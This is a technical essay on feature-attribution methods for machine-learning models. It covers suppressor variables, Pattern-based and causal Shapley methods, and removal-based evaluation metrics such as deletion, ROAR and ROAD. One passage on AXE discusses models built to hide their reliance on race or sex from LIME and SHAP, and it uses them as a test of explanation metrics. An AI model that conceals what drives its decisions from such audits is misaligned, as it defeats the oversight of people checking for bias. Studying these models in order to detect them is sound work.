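An attribution score can describe a model correctly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the outcome the model predicts. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure depends partly on age, so a model can predict the disease more accurately by using age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

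Suppose healthy people have a blood pressure of 100 plus half their age, the disease adds 20, and it is equally common at every age. A reading of 135 is then normal at 70 but a sign of disease at 30. The formula pressure − 0.5 × age separates the two groups perfectly, because it gives 100 for every healthy person and 120 for every ill one. With a 50-year-old as baseline, a 70-year-old's age gets an attribution of −10. A doctor could easily misread this as evidence that old age protects against the disease.

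When a model predicts a disease from blood pressure and age, age is a suppressor variable if it is unrelated to the disease but helps the model cancel noise in the blood pressure reading. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region only to subtract noise. Lighting and weather can be suppressors in photographs. Psychologists and statisticians have discussed suppressors since the 1940s, and some of their definitions also cover features weakly related to the outcome.

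### Two worked examples

Haufe and colleagues use a problem with two features. The outcome $Y$ is 1 (ill) or −1 (healthy) with equal probability, and

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2,$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are Gaussian noise with mean zero, variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, and correlation $c$. The noise is independent of $Y$. Only $X_1$ carries information about the outcome, but $X_2$ carries information about the noise in $X_1$. Given $X_2$, the best guess of $H_1$ is $(c s_1/s_2) X_2$, and subtracting it leaves

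$$X_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2} X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } s_1^2(1 - c^2).$$

The remaining noise is independent of $X_2$, so $X_2$ has nothing more to offer. The best classifier predicts illness when this quantity is positive. Scaled to length one, its weights are

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha \frac{c s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, $c s_1/s_2$ is 1.012 and $\alpha$ is 0.703. This gives weights of 0.70 on the informative feature, $X_1$, and −0.71 on the unrelated one, $X_2$. Using $X_2$ to cancel noise in $X_1$ cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises accuracy from 87 per cent with $X_1$ alone to 97 per cent with both features. Accuracy with $X_2$ alone is 50 per cent, which is chance level.

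The suppressor's weight can be much larger than that of the feature related to the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* gives an example with variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, where the weights are about 0.44 for the related feature and 0.90 for the suppressor. This order depends on the units. If each feature is measured in standard deviations, the weights become 0.62 and 0.35, so the suppressor's weight is smaller but still substantial. On that scale, the suppressor can never have the larger weight in this two-feature problem.

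The second example has no leftover noise. Let $X_1 = Y - X_2$, with $X_2$ independent of $Y$. The best model is $f = X_1 + X_2$, which equals $Y$ exactly. $X_2$ has a weight of 1, yet people with high and low values of $X_2$ get the same distribution of outputs. If $X_2$ rises by one unit in the world, $X_1$ falls by one unit and the output does not change, but if a clerk mistypes $X_2$ by one unit and leaves $X_1$ alone, the output is off by one unit. Haufe and colleagues say that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Here, the model uses $X_2$ if we judge by the clerk's error, but not if we judge by the change in the world.

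### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues' minimum requirement for attributions, the statistical association property, is that a score reliably different from zero implies statistical dependence on the outcome:

$$\phi_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y.$$

In both examples, this property requires a score of zero for $X_2$. A method that gives every feature a score of zero also satisfies the property, so testing for it can only detect false positives.

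Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, worked out what several methods return for a linear model, arguing that a method for deep networks should at least handle the simplest network. Gradients, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all return the weights, and LRP returns each weight times the feature's value. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* extended the analysis to many more methods, using the Gaussian example. The table applies the results to a person with $X_1 = 1.5$ and $X_2 = 1$, for whom the model's output is 0.34.

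| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, deconvnet, guided backpropagation | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| LRP, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline | 1.05 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, interventional version | 1.05 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, observational version | 0.58 | −0.23 |
| Change needed to reach the nearest counterfactual | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Pattern (covariance with the output) | 0.91 | 0 |

LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to the first row. For Integrated Gradients, the paper gives a formula with squared feature values, which is wrong for a linear model. The correct score is the weight times the feature's difference from its baseline, which is also non-zero for $X_2$ unless $X_2$ equals its baseline value.

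The observational version of SHAP can still give $X_2$ a nonzero score, even though it takes the correlations in the data into account. Knowing $X_2$ alone leaves the expected output at zero, but the Shapley value also averages in the case where $X_1$ is already known. In that case, $X_2$ shows how much of the reading is noise, so learning it changes the expected output, and half of that change goes into the score for $X_2$.

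The Pattern method, which Haufe and other colleagues proposed in 2014 for brain imaging, passes because it asks a different question. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For the suppressor this is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_2, f) = \alpha \left( c s_1 s_2 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2} s_2^2 \right) = 0.$$

The best model's output does not covary with $X_2$, because the model has removed everything that would. Two other methods pass for the same reason. One plots the model's average output among cases that share a feature's value, and the other measures how much that average varies. All of these methods need the data as well as the model.

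The zero score depends on the model being the best one. If training had stopped at weights of 0.70 and −0.50, the covariance would be about 0.10, and the Pattern method would give a non-zero score to a feature that is still independent of the outcome. That score would violate the property, although it would be useful for showing that the model had not fully corrected for age.

Kindermans and colleagues also explain why weights are a poor guide to the signal. To cancel the noise, the weight vector has to be perpendicular to the direction in which the noise moves the features. If that direction changes, the weights must change too, even if the signal stays the same. They then looked for the same effect in VGG-16, an image network. For each neuron, they subtracted an estimate of the signal from the input and checked how well the remainder still predicted the neuron's output. In the higher layers,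 an estimate based on the weights did little better than a random direction, while patterns learned from data did much better. The patterns were expected to do well, even on new images, because they were optimized for this same criterion. The poor result for the weights is more informative, and it suggests that deep networks also cancel a good deal of noise.

### Why removal metrics reward the suppressor

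Many evaluations remove a feature and count the attribution as faithful if the model gets worse when a high-scoring feature goes. In the Gaussian example, setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the model's squared error by

$$\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2 \approx 0.25,$$

and shuffling its values among people raises it by twice as much. In terms of accuracy, removal takes the model from 97 to 87 per cent, and shuffling takes it to 81. Shuffling does more damage because the model goes on subtracting a correction that now belongs to somebody else.

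The example can be extended with a third feature, $X_3$, that is pure noise, unrelated to the others, and ignored by the model. Some metrics remove the lowest-ranked feature first and reward rankings that keep accuracy high. Accuracy after the first removal is 97 per cent if $X_2$ is ranked above $X_3$, and 87 per cent if it is ranked below. The Pattern method gives both features zero, so if the tie is broken at random, it produces the worse ranking half the time. These metrics therefore favour the method that violates the statistical association property over the Pattern method, which satisfies it.

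Retraining the model after the removal does not change this, since 87 per cent is also the best any classifier can do with $X_1$ alone. The metric reflects a real contribution from $X_2$. Haufe and colleagues conclude that removal metrics share the limitations of the methods they are used to evaluate. That seems right for anyone who wants scores to reflect association with the outcome, and removing the feature more carefully would not fix the problem.

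### Does the suppressor deserve a score?

The −0.71 can be defended as correct because the model does rely on $X_2$. Editing $X_2$ changes the model's output, and removing it lowers accuracy by ten points. A faithful attribution should reflect this reliance. A zero would be a mistake under Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' ground truth, which is the effect of removing a feature. A developer who dropped $X_2$ as an unused feature would make the model less accurate.

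Knowing which features the model uses also reveals risks that would otherwise be hidden. Suppose the classifier is used at a hospital where the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. The same weights now give 81 per cent accuracy, worse than the 87 per cent of a model that doesn't use $X_2$. An engineer who had seen a score of zero for $X_2$ would have had no reason to check for this problem.

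Haufe and colleagues answer by considering what people use attributions for. A physician who knows that the disease is equally common at all ages may see a large score for age and reject a model that works well. A researcher looking for new risk factors may spend years studying a variable unrelated to the disease. A patient or hospital that changes a suppressor may change the prediction but will not change the illness. In hiring, an auditor would judge a model that exploits a link between sex and job performance very differently from one that uses sex to remove an irrelevant difference from some other measure, such as a test score, but a non-zero score for sex could mean either.

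This reply is right about expert validation and scientific discovery, because both depend on reading a score as a claim about the outcome, and for a suppressor that claim is false. But it doesn't show that the score is false as a claim about the model. The defenders assume that the target is local sensitivity, the effect of removal or a share of the output, which are all facts about $f$, while the critics assume that it is at least association with the outcome, which is a fact about the data. Once either target is chosen, the Gaussian example has a definite answer, because the model uses $X_2$ and $X_2$ is independent of $Y$.

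The hiring auditor needs to know both how much a feature affects the model and whether it is associated with the outcome. A feature with a large effect on the model and no association with the outcome could be a suppressor, or it could matter only in combination with another feature. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how the data were generated, which neither score provides.

### Methods built to reject suppressors

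The formulas so far are for linear models. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to carry the idea further.

PatternLocal, by Gjølbye and colleagues, starts from a local linear approximation of the model, such as LIME's, with weights $w$. It then takes real training examples, weights them by their closeness to the input, and scores each feature by its covariance with the approximation's output $\tilde y = w \cdot X$:

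$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{near}}(X_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{near}}(\tilde y) + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that stabilizes the estimate. They illustrate it with three features built from independent Gaussian quantities $S_1$, $S_2$ and $D$:

$$X_1 = S_1 + D, \qquad X_2 = S_2 - D, \qquad X_3 = D, \qquad Y = \mathrm{sign}(S_1 S_2).$$

A model can recover the outcome from the sign of $(X_1 - X_3)(X_2 + X_3)$, where $X_3$ only cancels $D$. When $S_1 = 2$ and $S_2 = 1$, the slopes of this product with respect to $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 1, 2 and 1, so a gradient gives the suppressor $X_3$ as much credit as $X_1$. PatternLocal gives the three features 1, 2 and 0, up to a common factor.

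The suppressor's score is exactly zero only for a wide neighbourhood, because the proof uses the covariances of the whole population. If $S_1$, $S_2$ and $D$ all have variance 1 and closeness follows a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are proportional to 0.58, 0.92 and 0.17. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the scores approach the gradient. The user therefore has to trade off removing the suppressor, which requires a wide neighbourhood, against keeping the explanation local, which requires a narrow one.

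Read literally, the statistical association property is one that PatternLocal does not satisfy in this example. Each feature on its own is independent of $Y$, as with the two coins whose match is the outcome, so all three features should receive zero attribution. Although PatternLocal was designed to reject suppressors, it credits $X_1$ and $X_2$ because it measures covariance with the model's local approximation and not with the outcome. Gjølbye and colleagues chose this deliberately, writing that the true label would "explain the task, not the model".

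The evidence that PatternLocal works on images is mixed. On synthetic pictures with suppressors built in, it beat the other attribution methods on most of the nonlinear tasks, but Gjølbye and colleagues had tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which a user with real data could not do. PatternLocal also had more settings to tune than LIME. On brain scans with artificial lesions, it did worse than Integrated Gradients when the evaluation included every region. It came closest to the true lesion locations only when Gjølbye and colleagues limited the evaluation to regions with scores above 0.9. PatternLocal also needs training data near each input, and the images must be aligned so that a given position means the same thing in all of them.

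*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) deals with models that add up one curve per feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. A curve can slope steeply for a feature that only cancels noise, yet people often read the curves as the effect of age or weight on risk. The paper's method, PatternGAM, refits each curve in a regression with a single predictor, which flattens the curve if the feature has no association with the outcome. In a model of deaths among hospital patients, the method revealed a suppressor, which only cancelled noise, and a somewhat informative feature that the model used in the opposite direction to its association with death, so a doctor reading the original curve would have got the direction of that risk wrong.

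The method in *cc-Shapley* is meant to reject suppressors and still credit features that matter only in combination. The main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test. Glucose depends on carbohydrate intake $C$ and on diabetes, which 15 per cent of patients have:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $Y$ is 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. With a reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is over 99 per cent if $C$ is 30 and under 2 per cent if $C$ is 90, because a large breakfast accounts for the high glucose. Observational Shapley values therefore count a big breakfast as evidence against diabetes. That is sound reasoning about this patient's reading, and absurd as a statement about what breakfast does to people.

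cc-Shapley changes how the other features enter. Instead of observing them, it asks what would happen if someone set them:

$$E[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)],$$

where $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means fixing the features in $S$ by intervention. If someone fixes the patient's glucose by hand, it no longer says anything about breakfast or diabetes, and breakfast gets a score of zero. Glucose still benefits from the breakfast information, since a reading is more telling once the intake is fixed. Martin and Haufe, who devised the method, prove that any feature with no open causal or statistical path to the outcome gets zero. The two coins keep their scores, because each of them is a cause of the match even though neither predicts it alone. That breaks the literal property again, this time for a good reason.

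This approach requires a causal diagram of all the variables, which researchers rarely have, and a number of model fits that grows exponentially with the number of features. Such a diagram makes little sense for images, where a given pixel shows a different thing in every picture. The formula also contains the outcome $Y$ but not the model $f$, so its scores describe the disease and its causes. Two hospitals with very different models for the same patients would get the same scores, even if one of the models had learned to rely on something it shouldn't.

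## Tests that remove or alter features

The removal metrics that reward suppressors are also commonly used to test attributions on real models. They don't require knowing the correct attribution in advance. The tester removes the features with the highest or lowest scores and measures how much the model's output changes.

### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

Bach and colleagues tested LRP by flipping pixels in images whose pixels had only two values. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs:

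1. Divide the photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked square with random values and run the model again.
3. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones altered, and continue for $L$ steps.
4. Average the drops in output.

If $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ replacements, the result is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big],$$

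averaged over 5,040 photographs. A higher number means that the output fell faster. LRP's rankings beat those of gradients and the deconvnet on all three datasets. All five researchers had also worked on LRP, so a replication by someone else would carry more weight.

*RISE* (2018) introduced two variants that remain in wide use. Deletion plots the probability of the class as the highest-ranked pixels disappear, and a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blanked image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good. With $p_k$ for the probability after $k$ of $n$ steps, the area is

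$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}.$$

Suppose the lender scores the refused loan applicant using the model with the extra penalty, and converts a score of $f$ into a probability of refusal of $1/(1 + e^f)$. Removing a feature means replacing its value with the average applicant's. Shapley values and occlusion both rank debt first, late payments second and income last. Removing debt raises the score from −1.6 to 0.0, which lowers the probability of refusal from 0.83 to 0.50. Removing late payments as well lowers it to 0.38. Once income is also removed, the inputs are those of the average applicant, and the probability is 0.29.

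| Order of removal | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, late payments, income | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Late payments, debt, income | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Income, late payments, debt | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

The second row orders the features by gradient size. It does slightly worse, and the reverse of the Shapley order does worst.

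A deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores. Shapley values of −1.3, −0.8 and −0.4 give the same curve as occlusion scores of −1.6, −1.1 and −0.4, and so would scores of −100, −2 and −1. The curve therefore cannot be used to detect a score of the wrong size.

Insertion for the first row starts from the average applicant and adds the debt, then the late payments, then the income. This produces the same altered applicants as the last row, in reverse order, so the insertion area is also 0.62. Insertion therefore checks the bottom of the ranking, as removing the lowest-ranked features first would. *READ* (2026), which evaluates attributions for video, omits that removal test because it duplicates insertion. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pick out a small decisive region, while insertion favours maps that spread credit more widely.

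The tester must also choose what replaces the removed pixels. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's average colour, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

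Researchers who work on text often use two measures that Sarpong and Commey trace to DeYoung and colleagues. Let $r$ be the set of words with the highest scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence in its prediction when the words an attribution highlights are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, and it should be small. An attribution can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either word alone may make the model as confident that the review is positive as both together. An attribution that highlights only "superb" then scores zero on both measures, which is ideal for sufficiency but poor for comprehensiveness.

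Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, also checks the size of the scores. It draws a random change $I$ to the input and compares the change in output that the scores predict with the real one:

$$\text{infidelity} = E_I \Big[ \big( I \cdot \phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)] \big)^2 \Big].$$

Here $\phi$ is in units of output per unit of input, like a gradient. If the scores are already shares of the output, the prediction is the sum of the removed features' scores.

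Which method has the lower infidelity depends on which removals the test includes. If the test removes one of the applicant's features at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0, because its scores are exactly the resulting changes in output. The Shapley values for debt and late payments are each off by 0.3, which gives an infidelity of 0.06. If the test can remove any group of features, with all seven groups equally likely, the infidelity of occlusion rises to 0.10, while that of the Shapley values is 0.05. Occlusion's scores for debt and late payments add up to 2.7, because both include the penalty, but removing the two features together changes the output by 2.1.

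### Damage or lost information

The main fault of all these tests is that the altered inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. For example, a network trained on ordinary photographs may be tested on photographs with a third of their pixels turned grey. If its output drops, the cause may be the loss of important information or the unfamiliar grey patches themselves.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. Their image network was 76.7 per cent accurate on ImageNet, but only 0.5 per cent accurate when they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held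 most of the information needed to recognize the object, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar. A steep deletion curve could have the same cause.

### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed an attribution for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network learns that the replacement colour carries no information, so a drop in its accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information. They trained five networks for each setting and used the datasets ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap (bird photographs).

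They tested 18 versions of attribution methods against two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking and an edge-detecting filter. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, where lower is better.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
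| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The three basic methods did worse than random, except that guided backpropagation was slightly ahead at 10 per cent removal on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues' figures show this exception, although their text says the methods did worse at every level of removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both add random noise to the image 15 times and compute an attribution each time. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the scores, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the unsquared scores, was no better than random.

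The basic methods did poorly partly because the test ranked signed scores from highest to lowest, which put pixels with strong evidence against the class last. Squaring the scores first, so that pixels were ranked by magnitude, made the basic methods slightly better than random.

One objection to ROAR is that it tests a new model rather than the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, they argue, either the pixels were uninformative to the model or other pixels carry the same information. They expect to detect redundancy by removing more and more pixels until accuracy falls sharply.

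This reply doesn't cover a model that relies on the wrong feature, which is when a developer most needs a correct attribution. For the wolf classifier, a correct attribution highlights the snow. If someone removes the snow from every photograph and retrains, the new classifier can learn to recognize the animals and may be just as accurate. The correct attribution would then score poorly on ROAR.

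Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a similar problem. Only four of its 16 features were related to the outcome. They removed the other 12 first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until they began removing the four informative features. They concluded that only retraining exposes the bad ranking. But all 16 features shared a noise term, so the 12 were suppressors, and the linear model used them to cancel noise in the other four. The quick fall therefore reflected how that model worked. ROAR measures what a network of the same type could learn from the remaining data, which is closer to truth about the data than to truth about the model.

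### ROAD and the shape of the mask

Retraining can also penalize an attribution for being precise. If an attribution outlines a bird precisely, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped grey hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognize the species from the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the attribution scores poorly.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

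$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only $I(C; x' \mid M)$, the information about the class in the remaining pixel values. $I(C; M)$ is the information about the class in the mask's shape. The last term would offset $I(C; M)$, but it is zero when the network can determine exactly where the mask lies, which is nearly always possible with a fixed grey fill.

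The leak was large. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using only the masks and no pixel values. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adds a little random noise:

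$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

If the direct neighbours have brightness 100, 100, 110 and 110 and the diagonal ones have 90, 100, 110 and 120, the missing pixel gets 70 from the direct neighbours and 35 from the diagonal ones, for a total of 105. When several neighbouring pixels are missing, the program solves their equations together.

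Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in two tests, one removing the highest-scored pixels first and the other the lowest. When they filled the removed pixels with grey, the two rankings had almost no correlation (−0.01). Among the four methods based on Integrated Gradients, one came last in one test and first in the other. With ROAD's fill, the correlation between the tests rose to 0.61, and retraining no longer made much difference to the rankings. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the highest-scored pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the lowest were. They therefore dropped retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from over an hour to about half a minute.

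Tests can agree because they share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR and ROAD share a bias toward smooth attribution maps. They blurred finished maps with a standard filter, which uses only the map and so cannot add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. A different smoothing filter did nearly as well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported an earlier hint of this bias, when smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of methods that produce smoother maps.

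Blurring a map adds no information, but it could still make the map more accurate, as averaging often does for noisy measurements. But Song and colleagues also compared two kinds of random removal on bird photographs, neither of which involves the model. With half of each picture gone, retrained accuracy was 71 per cent if they removed scattered pixels and 28 per cent if they removed one solid rectangle. With 90 per cent gone, it was 62 per cent and 5 per cent. The shape of the removed area can thus produce a gap as large as the one between a random ranking and VarGrad in Hooker and colleagues' results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image, so some of that success may come from the shape of the removed area.

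ROAD's fill probably doesn't help with this. An isolated missing pixel is easy to restore from its neighbours, so removing scattered pixels destroys little information. Removing a large block destroys more, because the pixels in its middle have no intact neighbours. Song and colleagues still consider both tests usable, and recommend reporting how blurry each method's maps are alongside the results. Their evidence comes only from images, and the effect may differ for text or tables.

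### Correctness, or agreement with one kind of removal?

Even with a perfect way of removing features, a test can favor the attribution method that most resembles it. In the infidelity example, occlusion was the perfect method when the test removed one feature at a time, because occlusion does the same thing. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this argument. Many metrics alter an input and measure how well the attribution scores predict the results. For any such metric, one can define a method that chooses the scores that minimize the metric's error, and this method will be the best on that metric by construction. With small random changes to the input and squared error, this method approaches the gradient. With wider random changes it is a form of LIME, and with suitably weighted swaps between the input and an average, it is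 SHAP.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly remarks that when deletion and insertion tests for language models measure changes in probability, a method that scores each token by the effect of zeroing it should in theory be unbeatable. This is certain only for the first token removed. Suppose an application gets 1 point if at least one of two guarantors has signed and 0.1 points for a letter from an employer. With all three present, zeroing either guarantor changes nothing, so this method ranks the letter first. The outputs along its deletion curve are 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0, with an area of 0.85 (lower is better). Removing the guarantors first gives 1.1, 1.1, 0.1 and 0, with an area of 0.58. When features can substitute for each other, finding the best ranking for deletion requires searching over groups of features.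 *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) follows this logic and presents a method that optimizes the deletion and insertion areas directly, so a good result on those areas shows that the optimization worked.

Removal metrics can measure correctness only if the chosen target is the effect of removing features, as it is for Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, and if it is also settled which groups of features to remove and what to replace them with. For any other target, the metrics measure agreement with those choices. In the loan example, the size of the gradient got a worse deletion area than the Shapley values (0.52 against 0.48), although the gradient is exactly right about how the score responds to a slightly higher debt.

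### Predicting the output from the top features

Rawal and colleagues propose a metric, AXE, that alters nothing. It asks how well the features an attribution ranks highest predict the model's output on real data:

1. For each case, take the $n$ features with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.
2. Using only those features, find the $k$ most similar cases in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for those neighbours.
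4. Report the share of cases in which the prediction matches what the model really did.

If an attribution ranks debt as the most important feature in a refusal, AXE with $n = 1$ and $k = 5$ finds the five applicants with the closest debts and checks whether the lender refused most of them. The target is the model's decision, not whether the applicant later repaid.

Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with two removal-style metrics on deceptive models like those Slack and colleagues built, which are designed to hide their reliance on a protected feature, such as race or sex, from LIME or SHAP. They wrote one set of explanations that named the protected feature as most important and another that named a harmless decoy. A good metric should rate the first set as better. AXE did so in all ten combinations of model and dataset. A metric that measures how much the output changes when the top feature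 is altered failed in three of the ten, and a metric that alters the remaining features failed in seven.

This is good evidence that AXE resists one kind of trickery, but the test was favourable because a single feature determined almost every real decision and so predicted it almost perfectly. In other cases AXE can be wrong about what the model uses. If a lender decides by neighbourhood alone and neighbourhood closely tracks race, an explanation that names race scores nearly the same as one that names neighbourhood. If the output depends on whether two coins match, neither coin predicts it alone, and with $n = 1$ every explanation does about as well as a guess. AXE also ignores the signs of attributions, so it cannot detect when an explanation wrongly shows debt counting in the applicant's favour. Its target is a feature's association with the model's output rather than the effect of removing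 that feature.

### Training a model to expect missing inputs

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, keep removal as the target and change the model instead. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in gaps. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, with a special mask token, and the model has to restore them. A text with a masked token is therefore an ordinary input for this model, and the effect of removing token $i$ on the raw score $\ell_y$ of an output token $y$,

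$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

is not a reaction to something strange. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The scores must predict the change in output to within a stated tolerance, and training must have covered inputs of the kind the removal produces. Zeroed or padded tokens in ordinary language models fail the second condition.

Masking tokens in a model trained to fill gaps is the most direct answer to the out-of-distribution problem, because the drop in output no longer combines the effect of lost information with the effect of an unfamiliar input. Such a model learns to guess from whatever is still visible, so a token being absent means that the model doesn't know it, as in the conditional version of Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues objected that the conditional version requires $2^d$ distributions, but a masked language model approximates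 all of them with one network. As in the conditional version, if a prompt gives a name twice, masking one mention may change the output very little.

Madsen and colleagues compute their scores less directly than they define them. They use Integrated Gradients, with the mask token's embedding (its internal vector) as the baseline. They describe the path from there to the real token as made up of states the model was trained on, but only the two ends are. The points in between are mixtures of two embeddings, which no text produces. If only one token moves along the path, completeness makes its score equal to $\alpha_i$, which a single run with that token masked would give without any mixtures. If all the tokens move together, each score is a share of the total and need not equal $\alpha_i$. Madsen and colleagues' four interpretability metrics all concern the model's internal concepts, so they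 don't test how well the token scores predict the effect of removing a token.

The approach also requires control over training. Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so any loss in performance may be acceptable to a developer starting from scratch. Someone who wants to explain an existing model would have to fine-tune it on masked text, and would then be explaining a slightly different model.

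### Checking scores for internal features by steering

The same kind of test can be applied inside a model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to decide from those features whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and computed SHAP values for the probe. They then steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time and recorded how far this moved its score for the word "wonderful" relative to its score for "awful".

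Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP values had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the steering effects when the probe was linear, and 0.28 when it was a small neural network. Both correlations were weak but statistically significant. For the direction of the effects, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, and neither was significant.

It would be a mistake to conclude that SHAP computed the wrong numbers. The values describe the probe, and the steering effects belong to GPT-2, which may not use the features as the probe does. The result for direction also has a simpler explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, keeping the signs. For the linear probe, with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, that average is

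$$\Phi_j = w_j (\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the 2,000 sentences and $\mu_j$ its average over 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference between them is mostly chance, and so is the sign of $\Phi_j$. The plain weights $w_j$, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the steering effects.

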